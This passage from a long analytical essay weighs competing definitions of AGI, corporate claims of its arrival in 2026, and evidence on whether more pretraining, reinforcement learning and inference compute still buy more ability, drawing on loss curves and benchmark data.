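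Much of the rest of their paper is about who should choose the goals of AI research. They argue that definitions of AGI present choices about values as technical ones, and that calling a tool "general" lets its developers put off deciding what it is for. They add that pursuing AGI takes so much compute that a few large companies end up setting the direction of the field. They would prefer many specific goals, more evenly shared computing resources, and a say for more disciplines and communities. These are serious arguments against AGI as a goal, but they would still apply if AGI were clearly defined, and someone could accept all of them and still think the hardware claim is testable.

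Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also argue that a better definition of AGI would not be enough, because "intelligence" and "generality" carry associations that encourage hype however carefully researchers define them. Press coverage in 2026 suggests they are right about the hype. But physicists gave "force" and "work" exact meanings without changing how everyone else uses the words, so loose public usage need not prevent careful measurement.

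### Whether there is one thing to define

Even the "general" in AGI has several meanings. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight that machine-learning researchers use, including how many tasks a system can do, whether it could learn any task at all, and how well it handles data unlike its training data. A system can improve on one of these without improving on another. The range of tasks a system can attempt is also separate from how well it does them. In Musser's example, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models could barely write but could attempt almost anything.

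Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, go further in AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, an essay from May 2025. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a sensible milestone for the Manhattan Project because nobody could mistake the explosion and its effects were immediate. They expect neither to be true of AGI. They sort existing definitions into three groups and find a flaw in each:

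- Some definitions depend on a system's effect on the world, as in OpenAI's charter, which asks whether AI outperforms people at most economically valuable work. That is what most people care about, but it is not a property of the system. Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on patients.
- Others depend on what happens inside the system, such as whether it really understands causes. Researchers have no reliable way to observe this, and systems keep passing the behavioural tests meant to stand in for it.
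- The most common kind depends on test scores. These are easy to measure, but developers then train for the tests, and the resulting systems may be no more useful.

One difficulty underlies all three. People care about AGI because of the effects they expect from it, but a definition has to apply to a system before those effects occur. Narayanan and Kapoor think the link between a system's properties and its eventual effects is so loose that people will only be able to identify AGI in hindsight.

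This is a good argument against testing the hardware claim with a definition based on economic effects. It does less damage to the claim itself, which does not require AGI to arrive suddenly or obviously. "Rich country" has no sharp boundary either, but economists still study what makes countries rich. Narayanan and Kapoor also allow for one possible threshold, since progress could jump if AI systems became able to improve themselves without much human help. They want early warning of that, but point out that a system could have this ability without being AGI, and vice versa.

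### What companies gain from the word

For several years, large payments from OpenAI to Microsoft depended on the definition of AGI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite reports that the two companies agreed in 2023 to treat AGI as a system able to generate at least $100 billion in profit, which is very different from the test in OpenAI's charter. Until this year, OpenAI would have stopped sharing revenue with Microsoft once it reached AGI. According to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, the companies changed this on 27 April 2026, and the payments now run through 2030 whether or not OpenAI reaches AGI.

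OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes him as calling AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Days earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*, chief executive Sam Altman had called it at best "an irrelevant marketing term".

The contract is weak evidence that OpenAI declared AGI for money, though the timing looks suspicious. Under the old terms, the company would have saved money by reaching AGI. It gave up that incentive four months before Brockman spoke, so in September it stood to gain mainly publicity.

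Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most AI chips, has made the claim twice. In March 2026, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him when AI would be able to start and run a billion-dollar company, and he answered that it already could. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that he had in mind an app that goes viral and then fades, and that he put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero. In September he wrote that "AGI has arrived" and, according to The Free Press Journal's *'AGI Has Arrived'*, credited Nvidia's hardware. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither Huang nor Brockman defined AGI or gave a test for it in September.

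But a commercial motive does not make a claim false, and people with no model to sell have reached the same conclusion. In a Nature commentary in early 2026, Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at American universities argued that current systems are generally intelligent "by reasonable standards", according to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Tree of Woe's *Well, That Happened Fast* quotes their starting point, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. This gives critics something definite to dispute, which Huang's September post did not.

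### Four definitions

Besides the definition in OpenAI's charter, three others come up often. In 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale of levels, which *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) summarises. Chollet's definition is about learning, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives its current wording. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, gives the most detailed definition.

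| Definition | What counts as AGI | What a tester has to measure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter (2018) | "Highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | Results in real jobs |
| Levels of AGI (2023) | A matter of degree, from level 1 to level 5, across a wide range of tasks | Rank among skilled adults, task by task |
| Chollet and ARC Prize | The ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person | How much experience a system needs to master something new |
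| Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) | The breadth and proficiency of a well-educated adult's mental abilities | Scores on adapted human ability tests, from 0% to 100% |

The levels separate how well a system performs from how many things it can do. A system at level 1, "emerging", is about as good as an unskilled person. Level 2 matches the median skilled adult, level 3 the top 10% and level 4 the top 1%, and level 5 outperforms everyone. The chess computer Deep Blue is at level 4, but only as a narrow system. With these levels, researchers can ask how far a system has progressed towards AGI instead of whether it is AGI. Google's follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), adds a list of the mental abilities that an AGI should match, because the field still lacks good measurements.

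Hendrycks and colleagues take their list from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists built up over a century by finding which test results tend to rise and fall together. It gives ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
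| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which grades definitions of AGI, rates this one highly for fixing its list of abilities in advance, so that nobody can drop one after seeing that a favoured system lacks it. But the paper also notes that the definition does not state whether a system may rely on prompting to show its abilities.

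The last points may be far harder to gain than the first, so GPT-5's score of 57% does not mean it was 57% of the way to AGI. The total is also a plain average of ten abilities, so a system that could never form a new memory could still score 90%. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes an alternative to this average. Multiplying the scores together instead would give a total of zero to any system that lacked one ability, including both models in the table.

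A deeper problem is that the theory describes people. Someone who does well on one part of a human ability test usually does fairly well on the others, so a short test is a reasonable guide to a person's overall ability. Models' abilities are much more uneven, and a model that can prove theorems can still miscount coffee mugs. Good results on ten human-style tests are therefore weaker evidence of a model's untested abilities than they would be for a person.

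### GPT-6 Astra against each definition

Astra is a good test case because it is the model Brockman and Huang were talking about. But it was not responsible for all of OpenAI's strongest achievements that month. AGI Society points out that a more capable internal model produced the Navier–Stokes proof, which Astra only formalised and verified.

Astra probably falls short of the charter's definition. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* gives Astra's scores on several tests of practical work. It completed 72.6% of OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, at about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor scored 65.7% and took 75 minutes. Astra scored 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a multi-step process. OpenAI's GDPval, which has tasks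 from 44 occupations, is much closer to the charter's wording, but Tech Trenches found no GDPval score in the launch materials.

More compute could plausibly raise these scores, since each generation of models has done better than the last. But part of the gap between Astra and the charter's definition has nothing to do with the model. More compute would not give an AI permission to run a clinical trial, or get a company to reorganise its work around AI.

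Astra's place on the scale of levels depends on the task. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, which puts it near the top of the scale for mathematics. Its office scores are much lower, and they do not show what share of skilled adults would have done better. Because the scale covers a wide range of tasks, ordinary work lowers Astra's overall rating. Astra is surely past level 1, so AGI in that weakest sense needs no more hardware. These scores do not show whether level 4 needs more.

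The evidence is strongest for Chollet's definition. ARC-AGI-3, the successor to his earlier puzzles, puts a system in an unfamiliar game without instructions, so the system has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public on the games and used the median number of moves on each level as its human baseline. Astra used fewer moves than this baseline on 96% of levels. If a learner is more efficient when it needs less experience, Astra was more efficient than people at these games.

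In terms of money, Astra was far less efficient than people. Its best run cost about $19,000, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $12.78 per game. To match the testers' cost per game, Astra would have had to play about 1,500 games for that $19,000, far more than the benchmark contains. If the human cost includes only the electricity a brain uses, the figure is about 28 million games. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would need neither the whole internet nor vast computing power to answer a simple query. By his standard, a model that succeeds only by using more hardware is further from AGI.

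The same tests also compared extra compute with better software. In ARC Prize's standard setup, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. Raising its reasoning effort from "low" to the maximum lifted its score from 17.5% to 62.7%, and the total cost of the run fell, probably because the model wasted fewer moves. In the second setup, the software also preserved Astra's reasoning from one move to the next, and it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every effort setting. Even at the lowest setting, it scored 34 percentage points higher than it had at maximum effort in the standard setup. Training Astra took a great deal of compute, but the remaining improvement came from better handling of its memory.

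Even so, ARC Prize does not consider Astra to be AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. It had said from the start that a perfect score would not be proof of AGI. In April, Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported that the best models scored below 1%. By 20 November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The table does not specify the setup, but its figure for GPT-6 matches the model's score with preserved reasoning.

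Astra's score on the ten abilities has to be guessed, because the website of *A Definition of AGI* still gives GPT-4 and GPT-5 as its examples. Astra would presumably get full marks for mathematics, but that adds only 10%, even if Astra is far better than the educated adult used as the standard. The main doubt is long-term memory, because keeping notes during a game is not the same as learning from weeks of work. A model that scores zero for storing memories cannot get above 90% overall.

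That score was zero for both GPT-4 and GPT-5, although the total more than doubled. ZDNet Korea's *GPT-5는 기억상실증 걸린 천재… MIT·스탠퍼드의 AGI진단, 근거는?* concludes that fixing this will take a new kind of structure, not larger models and more data. Two models are weak evidence for such a firm conclusion, but they do show that this ability did not improve along with the rest. Better hardware is more likely to help with speed, where both models scored 3%, because faster chips produce answers sooner.

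### How the definition moves the forecast

Forecasts of AGI differ by decades, and much of the difference comes from forecasters predicting different things. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would beat professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its June report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, gives the median answers of those who assumed it would happen this century. Superforecasters are people with unusually good records of prediction.

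| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas | Open-ended ability with language | Already reached by 2023 |
| Huang, March 2026 | An agent that creates a short-lived billion-dollar app | Already reached |
| Brockman, spring 2026 | Almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer, with uneven quality | "Within the next couple years" |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | Better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
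| Experts, 2026 | The same | 2050 |

The people in the table also differ in optimism and commercial interests, so the definition cannot explain the whole gap. The survey by Grace and colleagues comes closer to isolating its effect. The AI researchers surveyed gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. They gave the same odds of machines being able to fully automate every occupation by 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the second date should not be later than the first, yet the change of wording evidently moved the forecast by 69 years.

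The word "every" also has a large effect by itself. Suppose that there are 100 occupations, and that by some year AI has a 95% chance of having mastered each of them. It is then almost certain to have mastered most of them. If the chances are independent, the probability that it has mastered all 100 is

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6%

Progress in one occupation usually comes with progress in others, so the real figure would be between 0.6% and 95%. But two forecasters could agree completely about the technology and still give very different dates for AGI, because one defines it as AI that can do most occupations and the other as AI that can do all of them.

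The two dates allow for different hardware. If Brockman's milestone is two years away, developers will have to reach it with chips that already exist or are close to production. A milestone in 2050 leaves time for hardware and training methods that nobody has designed yet. When people disagree about whether AGI needs far more compute, those who say it does may have the later milestone in mind and their opponents the earlier one.

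### Measuring progress without agreeing on AGI

One reply is that people can tell which way a system is moving without knowing where the finish line is. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines progress as a rise in a theoretical score proposed by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter:

score = sum over all environments of 2^(−K) × V

V is the system's expected performance in an environment, meaning any task that a computer could simulate. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so a task that takes one more bit to describe counts half as much. There is no general way to calculate K, so the score is an ideal rather than a practical test. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give universal measures of this kind as an example of hidden value judgements, and the weights do favour tasks that are short to describe over tasks that matter to people.

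Windows on Theory (2023) gives a more practical version of this view. We have no good way to compare wealth across all of history, but we can count money within one place and time. In the same way, researchers can compare models of the same general design without ranking people, elephants and GPT-4 on one scale. These comparisons are enough to test whether more compute makes language models better, but they cannot show that AGI needs more compute, because even if each tenfold increase brings a reliable gain, AGI could be one such increase away or ten.

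Another reply is to replace the word "AGI" with concrete milestones. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) asked whether Astra could make progress on ten tasks that he and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage had bet on at the end of 2024. As far as Marcus knew, no AI had done any of them. According to AGI Society, the two had agreed that success on eight would be strong evidence of generality.

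Choosing the milestones revives some of the disagreement over what counts as AGI. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* argues that several of the ten tasks look more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI. It also notes that Marcus helped write a different definition, based on ten abilities, before he turned to the bet.

Still, this reply helps the hardware claim most, because it makes the claim testable. Defenders of "AGI needs more compute" can answer any result by saying that the latest system isn't AGI, whereas "No model trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP will complete eight of these ten tasks" could be proved wrong. Completing eight of the ten tasks is also the kind of specific goal that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend. But each answer covers only its own milestone. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to nearly perfect in about five months, and the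 organisation behind it still would not call the result AGI.

In his November post for OpenAI, Pachocki keeps the idea of a single measure and suggests that loss could become "a shared benchmark for general intelligence". Unlike most benchmarks, which become useless once models pass them, loss stays useful. Developers have a long record of it, and it applies equally to models designed by people and those designed by other models.

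Defining intelligence as lower loss is a seriously flawed way to settle the argument about hardware, because the claim that more compute brings more intelligence then follows almost automatically from the scaling laws. Progress from post-training, such as the step from GPT-4o to o1, would hardly count. Pachocki concedes that loss does not correspond to any task people care about, and he names no level at which a model would be AGI.

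His own use for the measure avoids most of these problems. He wants developers to agree on a level of loss that none of them will go below until they have reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. They would need a shared set of test text and a number they all trust, but they would not have to decide whether any model is AGI.

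## Whether more computing power still buys more ability

Pachocki wants developers to watch loss because he expects lower loss to keep bringing new abilities. GPT-4.5, the product of OpenAI's first much larger pretraining run after GPT-4, gave many people reason to doubt this. OpenAI released it on 27 February 2025. Few users were impressed, and about six weeks later the company announced that it would retire the model.

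OpenAI has not published how much compute it used to train it. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow assumes ten times as much as for GPT-4. Epoch AI's ranges for the number of chips and the length of the training run imply 1 to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, if the chips ran at 35% of their rated speed. That is 5 to 23 times the estimate for GPT-4, so a factor of ten is reasonable.

### Why GPT-4.5 disappointed

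Perhaps the returns to pretraining were running out. tmychow checked this against Meta's Llama 3 series, eight text-only models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. Meta released them within eight months of one another, so its training methods probably changed little, and most of the difference in their benchmark scores should come from compute. When tmychow extrapolated from those scores to GPT-4.5's compute, the model's scores matched the prediction or slightly exceeded it. The test isn't clean, because GPT-4.5 also benefited from two more years of progress in post-training, and nobody outside OpenAI can test the model as it was before that stage. Still, the result gives no sign that ten times the compute had stopped bringing the usual improvement.

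The competition had changed. GPT-4 only had to beat GPT-3.5, but by early 2025 OpenAI had also released GPT-4 Turbo, several versions of GPT-4o and its first reasoning models. OpenAI's own launch video for GPT-4.5 showed the new model doing worse than o3-mini, which cost a fiftieth as much.

A shortage of chips explains why OpenAI did not attempt its usual hundredfold increase. Transformer cites an estimate that inference took 44% of the company's compute, so a run that used half of its chips for three months would have stopped nearly all other research. But the shortage does not explain why GPT-5, released six months after GPT-4.5, probably used less compute, since OpenAI had already had enough chips for a run of GPT-4.5's size.

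Cheaper gains from post-training explain GPT-5 better. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI spends $200 million on pretraining GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training it, a ratio that was normal until late 2024. With the methods behind reasoning models, the same $2 million of post-training gives equal performance after only $20 million of pretraining, so the final run costs $22 million instead of $202 million. Epoch AI had little data for these numbers, and the saving differs between benchmarks, but even a much smaller saving would have been hard to ignore.

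OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, because reinforcement learning on a large model takes many experiments and a large supply of specially prepared problems, and Anthropic's models were already beating OpenAI's at coding.

Other companies made similar choices. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its compute, although the largest training runs were growing fivefold a year. According to Transformer, xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but testers did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some people in the industry suspect that it lacked the better methods xAI's competitors were using. It seems that a larger pretraining run still brought gains in 2025, but that developers could get bigger gains by spending the same money in other ways.

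### Practice and longer answers

The new methods use hardware in two ways. During reinforcement learning, a reasoning model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as competition mathematics. It writes out its reasoning, often many times for each problem, and training makes the reasoning that led to right answers more likely. Because no person has to mark the answers, a developer can add more training as long as it has chips and suitable problems.

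The trained model can then use more inference compute on each question, because it has learned to make good use of a long chain of thought. Every extra token takes another forward pass, so an answer with 30 times as many tokens takes at least 30 times as much compute to produce.

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord tries to separate what models gain from reinforcement learning and what they gain from writing longer answers. He compares Claude Sonnet 3.6 with Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model that Anthropic probably built from it. When both wrote answers of the same length, Sonnet 3.7 did only slightly better on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Most of its advantage came from writing about 30 times as much. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning added roughly 1% to the cost of training the first reasoning models, while letting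 them write at full length multiplied the cost of each answer by 30.

A developer pays for training once but for inference every time someone asks a question, so ability that depends on long answers keeps using hardware long after training has finished. Customers are also asking the strongest models more often. According to OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence*, weekly requests to its frontier models rose 3.5-fold per active business user between 20 April and 22 November 2026, while requests to all its models rose 1.4-fold.

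### What reinforcement learning returns

Ord uses two charts that OpenAI published with o1 to measure the returns to more compute. Both show the model's AIME score over a hundredfold increase in compute, one for reinforcement learning and the other for inference.

- With 100 times the inference compute, the score rose from about 20% to 80%, or 30 percentage points for each factor of ten.
- With 100 times the reinforcement learning, it rose from about 33% to 66%, or 16.5 points for each factor of ten.

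The slope for reinforcement learning is roughly half that for inference, so the same gain needs about twice as many factors of ten in compute. Going from 20% to 80% takes 100 times the inference compute but 10,000 times the reinforcement learning compute. Taken literally, the second pair of numbers gives a factor of about 4,000, but a later chart supports Ord's round figure of 10,000. It shows that across o1 and o3, a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute took the score from 26% to 88%.

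Ord also makes a much rougher comparison with pretraining. Two older studies put the inference compute needed to match a hundredfold increase in training compute at about 1,000 times. A hundredfold increase is about one whole-numbered GPT step, so if reinforcement learning again needs twice as many factors of ten, the equivalents are:

| Use of compute | Increase that matches one GPT step |
|---|---|
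| Pretraining | 100-fold |
| Inference | about 1,000-fold |
| Reinforcement learning | about 1,000,000-fold |

The last row could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more, because it depends on two uncertain conversions and one of the older studies was about board games.

Ord argues that reasoning models could improve quickly despite such poor returns because developers started with almost no reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining compute, or only about 9%. Once the two are equal, the same tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11, or 5.5-fold. A chart from xAI suggests that Grok 4 had reached that point by July 2025. In November 2025, Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning before reinforcement learning stopped producing gains for little extra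 compute. After that, he thought, developers would mostly be giving models more time to think rather than making them more intelligent.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, accepts that the gains from reinforcement learning come largely through longer answers. It treats the factor of 10,000 with caution because that figure rests on slopes read from a few points on charts. It also argues that reinforcement learning lets a model do some tasks it could not have done before with any amount of inference compute, which Ord's comparison leaves out. The two uses of hardware are therefore not interchangeable.

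The slope also depends on the training method. Epoch AI points to a 2025 scaling study in which the best recipe for reinforcement learning had more than twice the slope of GRPO, a common algorithm. In notes on that study titled *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, leonericsson (2025) calls it the first structured attempt to establish how reinforcement learning scales. Earlier experiments had differed in so many small ways that their results often conflicted. Doubling the slope would close the gap that Ord measured, because a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning would then be worth as much as a hundredfold increase in inference. But the study's experiments used far less compute than o1 or o3, and outsiders don't know how good OpenAI's method was when it drew its charts.

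The cost of long answers also falls quickly. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, but its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in those eight months. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the cost of a given level of ability generally falls five- to tenfold each year, though it warns that benchmarks overstate the ability of small models trained to imitate larger ones.

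Models improved faster once developers adopted these methods. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability and checked how well each curve predicted later results. Progress had sped up on three of the measures: ECI, METR's task lengths and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Two straight lines described the progress best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

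The fourth measure, an index from a programming benchmark called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, which may limit the advantage of reasoning models. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change. The other three measures concentrate on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers.

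This is good evidence that the new approach worked, but it does not show how much of the gain came from hardware. Within a few months, developers began using more reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more inference compute. All three need hardware, but they also depended on new methods.

### The fall in loss in 2026

OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly moved while reasoning models improved, but then it dropped. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed for METR the losses of the 13 models that OpenAI had disclosed two days earlier. They fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by 0.022 a year before that month and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. They left OpenAI's latest internal model out of the fit, although its loss is lower still.

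Other ways of fitting the trend give a factor of four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Even a fourfold acceleration needs explaining, because a scaling law with a floor implies that the fall should slow.

The least dramatic explanation is delayed research and compute, which gw (2026) proposes in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong. Greg Brockman had described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw says OpenAI had tried and failed to scale up pretraining during those two years. When it solved the problem, it could apply all the accumulated improvements together, with far more compute than its last successful runs had used. Outside estimates are that the largest runs take three to four months. gw counts five or six months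 between Spud and GPT-6.2, which is enough time for one or more larger runs if they overlapped. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but thinks another explanation should be accepted only if it is better.

Pachocki gives much the same account in a footnote to his post for OpenAI, where he attributes only a smaller part of the fall to help from AI. He adds that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

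Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models improved on certain tasks about twice as fast in 2026 as in earlier years. According to METR, the use of AI in research could account for about 80% of the acceleration.

The blogger nostalgebraist offers a simpler explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread that began in 2024. Anthropic may have scaled up reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. Each company's progress on ECI roughly doubled in speed once, in 2024 for OpenAI and in late 2025 for Anthropic. OpenAI's speedup came when it introduced reasoning models, and coding agents were then too weak to have caused it. I find this explanation at least as plausible as METR's, but it needs independent evidence of when Anthropic scaled up reinforcement learning. It also concerns test scores, so it cannot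 explain a fall in pretraining loss.

Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve comes partly from how the company measured it. The test text is code, and developers now include more code in training, so a model could improve on this text without improving much in general. Ivanov offers some evidence against this in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. He measured the losses of 19 open-weight reasoning models on code, web text and a mixture of other material, all written after the models' training data ended. Models that did well on one collection usually did well on the others.

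*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* raises a second problem. OpenAI changed the way it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for the change. A token that covers more text is harder to predict, so loss per token can rise even when the model is no worse. Because the change came in 2024, it could have hidden some progress before 2026 and exaggerated the difference between the two slopes, but it cannot have caused the fall that followed.

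Anthropic's loss curve makes a pure artefact less likely. According to 机器之心, the loss was 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023, 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and 0.225 for an internal model in November. It fell by about 0.020 a year between the first two models and then by 0.043 a year, roughly twice as fast. The recent rate is slightly overstated because the last model is unreleased. Anthropic's numbers are not comparable with OpenAI's because they come from different test text, but the direction is the same.

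According to Techkoll, METR finds Anthropic's acceleration less clear, partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. That fits gw's explanation well, because a company that had stalled for two years would have more to catch up on.

### Whether lower loss means more ability

Kaplan published Anthropic's curve partly to argue that loss is a poor basis for limits on AI development. He compares it with AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. 机器之心 gives the figures:

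| Model | Loss on its developer's test text | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

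From GPT-4o to o3, AECI rose by 22 points with almost no change in loss. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 10.5 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet at the same loss. A rule that limited loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. Loss therefore leaves out much of what developers achieved in those years.

But the table also shows that GPT-4.5 scored ten points higher than GPT-4o, and neither was a reasoning model. Some of that gain may come from post-training, but it is what one would expect if a larger pretraining run still brought more ability. Users were disappointed because o1 had already gained 15.5 points without a larger pretraining run.

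Even within one series of models, similar gains in ability can come with very different falls in loss. Fable 5.1 scored 4.7 points higher than Fable 5, with a loss only 0.002 lower. Fable 5.2 then gained another 4.8 points, but its loss fell by 0.011, more than five times as much. Comparisons between companies require more caution, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the configuration available to the public.

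Ivanov estimated how much of models' improvement is not reflected in lower loss. He fitted a formula that predicts a model's ECI score from its loss and release date, which together account for 90% of the variation in scores among his 19 models. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52% of the improvement (95% range: 35–75%) came without any fall in loss. Including the release date separates the effect of loss from the general tendency of models to improve over time. But 19 models released over 18 months are a small sample, and Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' closed models.

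The half of the gain in ability that pretraining loss doesn't explain may still depend on more computing power, because reinforcement learning and longer answers both use compute without changing that loss. Hardware accounts for only part of the other half, since better data and methods also lower the loss.

In 2026, OpenAI's loss began to fall about seven times as fast, but neither ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a change in trend at that point. In a research note of 5 December, which Techkoll summarises, three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens. Improving that skill could raise benchmark scores while loss stays flat, and the balance between this kind of progress and progress from lower loss may have changed over time at OpenAI. METR presents this as a hypothesis, but it fits the table, with reasoning driving progress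 from GPT-4o to o3 and pretraining contributing more after that.

If that is right, a sevenfold acceleration in one source of progress only kept overall progress on its existing trend. That could mean gains from reinforcement learning were slowing, as Ord predicted, and pretraining made up the difference. Nobody has published the figures that would test this. Either way, Ord was too quick to suggest that inference would be the only remaining way to turn compute into better results. Pretraining had stalled when he wrote, but the stall ended within months.

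### Gradual gains and sudden abilities

Benchmark indices average over many tasks, so they can hide sudden changes in particular abilities. Pachocki calls such abilities "emergent", and they are his main reason to care about loss. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year when it upgraded to the model with a loss of about 0.76, which began to solve them one after another.

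Sceptics about emergence argue that the jump may come from the test. The arithmetic is the same as in LeCun's argument about accumulating errors. If a proof needs 20 steps and a model gets each one right with probability p, it completes the proof with probability p²⁰:

| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of completing the proof |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 98% | 67% |

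The model improves gradually at single steps, but someone who counts only finished proofs sees it go from almost always failing to fairly reliable. Open problems are an extreme case because a nearly correct proof counts as a failure. As with LeCun's argument, the calculation overstates the effect for reasoning models, which can fix some of their mistakes.

Pachocki's account is compatible with both views, and the practical effect on mathematics was sudden in either case. To tell them apart, OpenAI would have to give the same problems to models with losses between 0.90 and 0.76 and score their partial progress. A smooth rise would suggest that the ability had been growing all along. The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to pay for a larger run, because a developer can extrapolate a smooth curve but can't plan around a jump at an unknown point.

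*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* questions whether lower loss was the cause, since almost everything else about these models was improving too.

### How much of the fall compute could have bought

Outsiders would need to know the compute used for each point on the loss curves to work out how much of these gains came from hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic have published the losses but not the compute. GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 are one of the few pairs of models with estimates of both.

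GPT-4.5 used roughly ten times as much compute as GPT-4, and its loss was just under 4% lower, at 0.876 against about 0.91. For a tenfold increase in compute, the 2020 scaling law implies a fall of 11%, while the Chinchilla formula implies about 4% at the loss Chinchilla had reached. The match with the Chinchilla formula means little, because the formula describes different text and the change in tokens may have hidden part of GPT-4.5's improvement. Still, the difference between the two GPT models suggests that added compute was reducing loss by less than it had in the years before GPT-4.

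The two rates give very different answers for what followed. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is 0.115 below GPT-4.5's. If developers had achieved this with larger runs alone:

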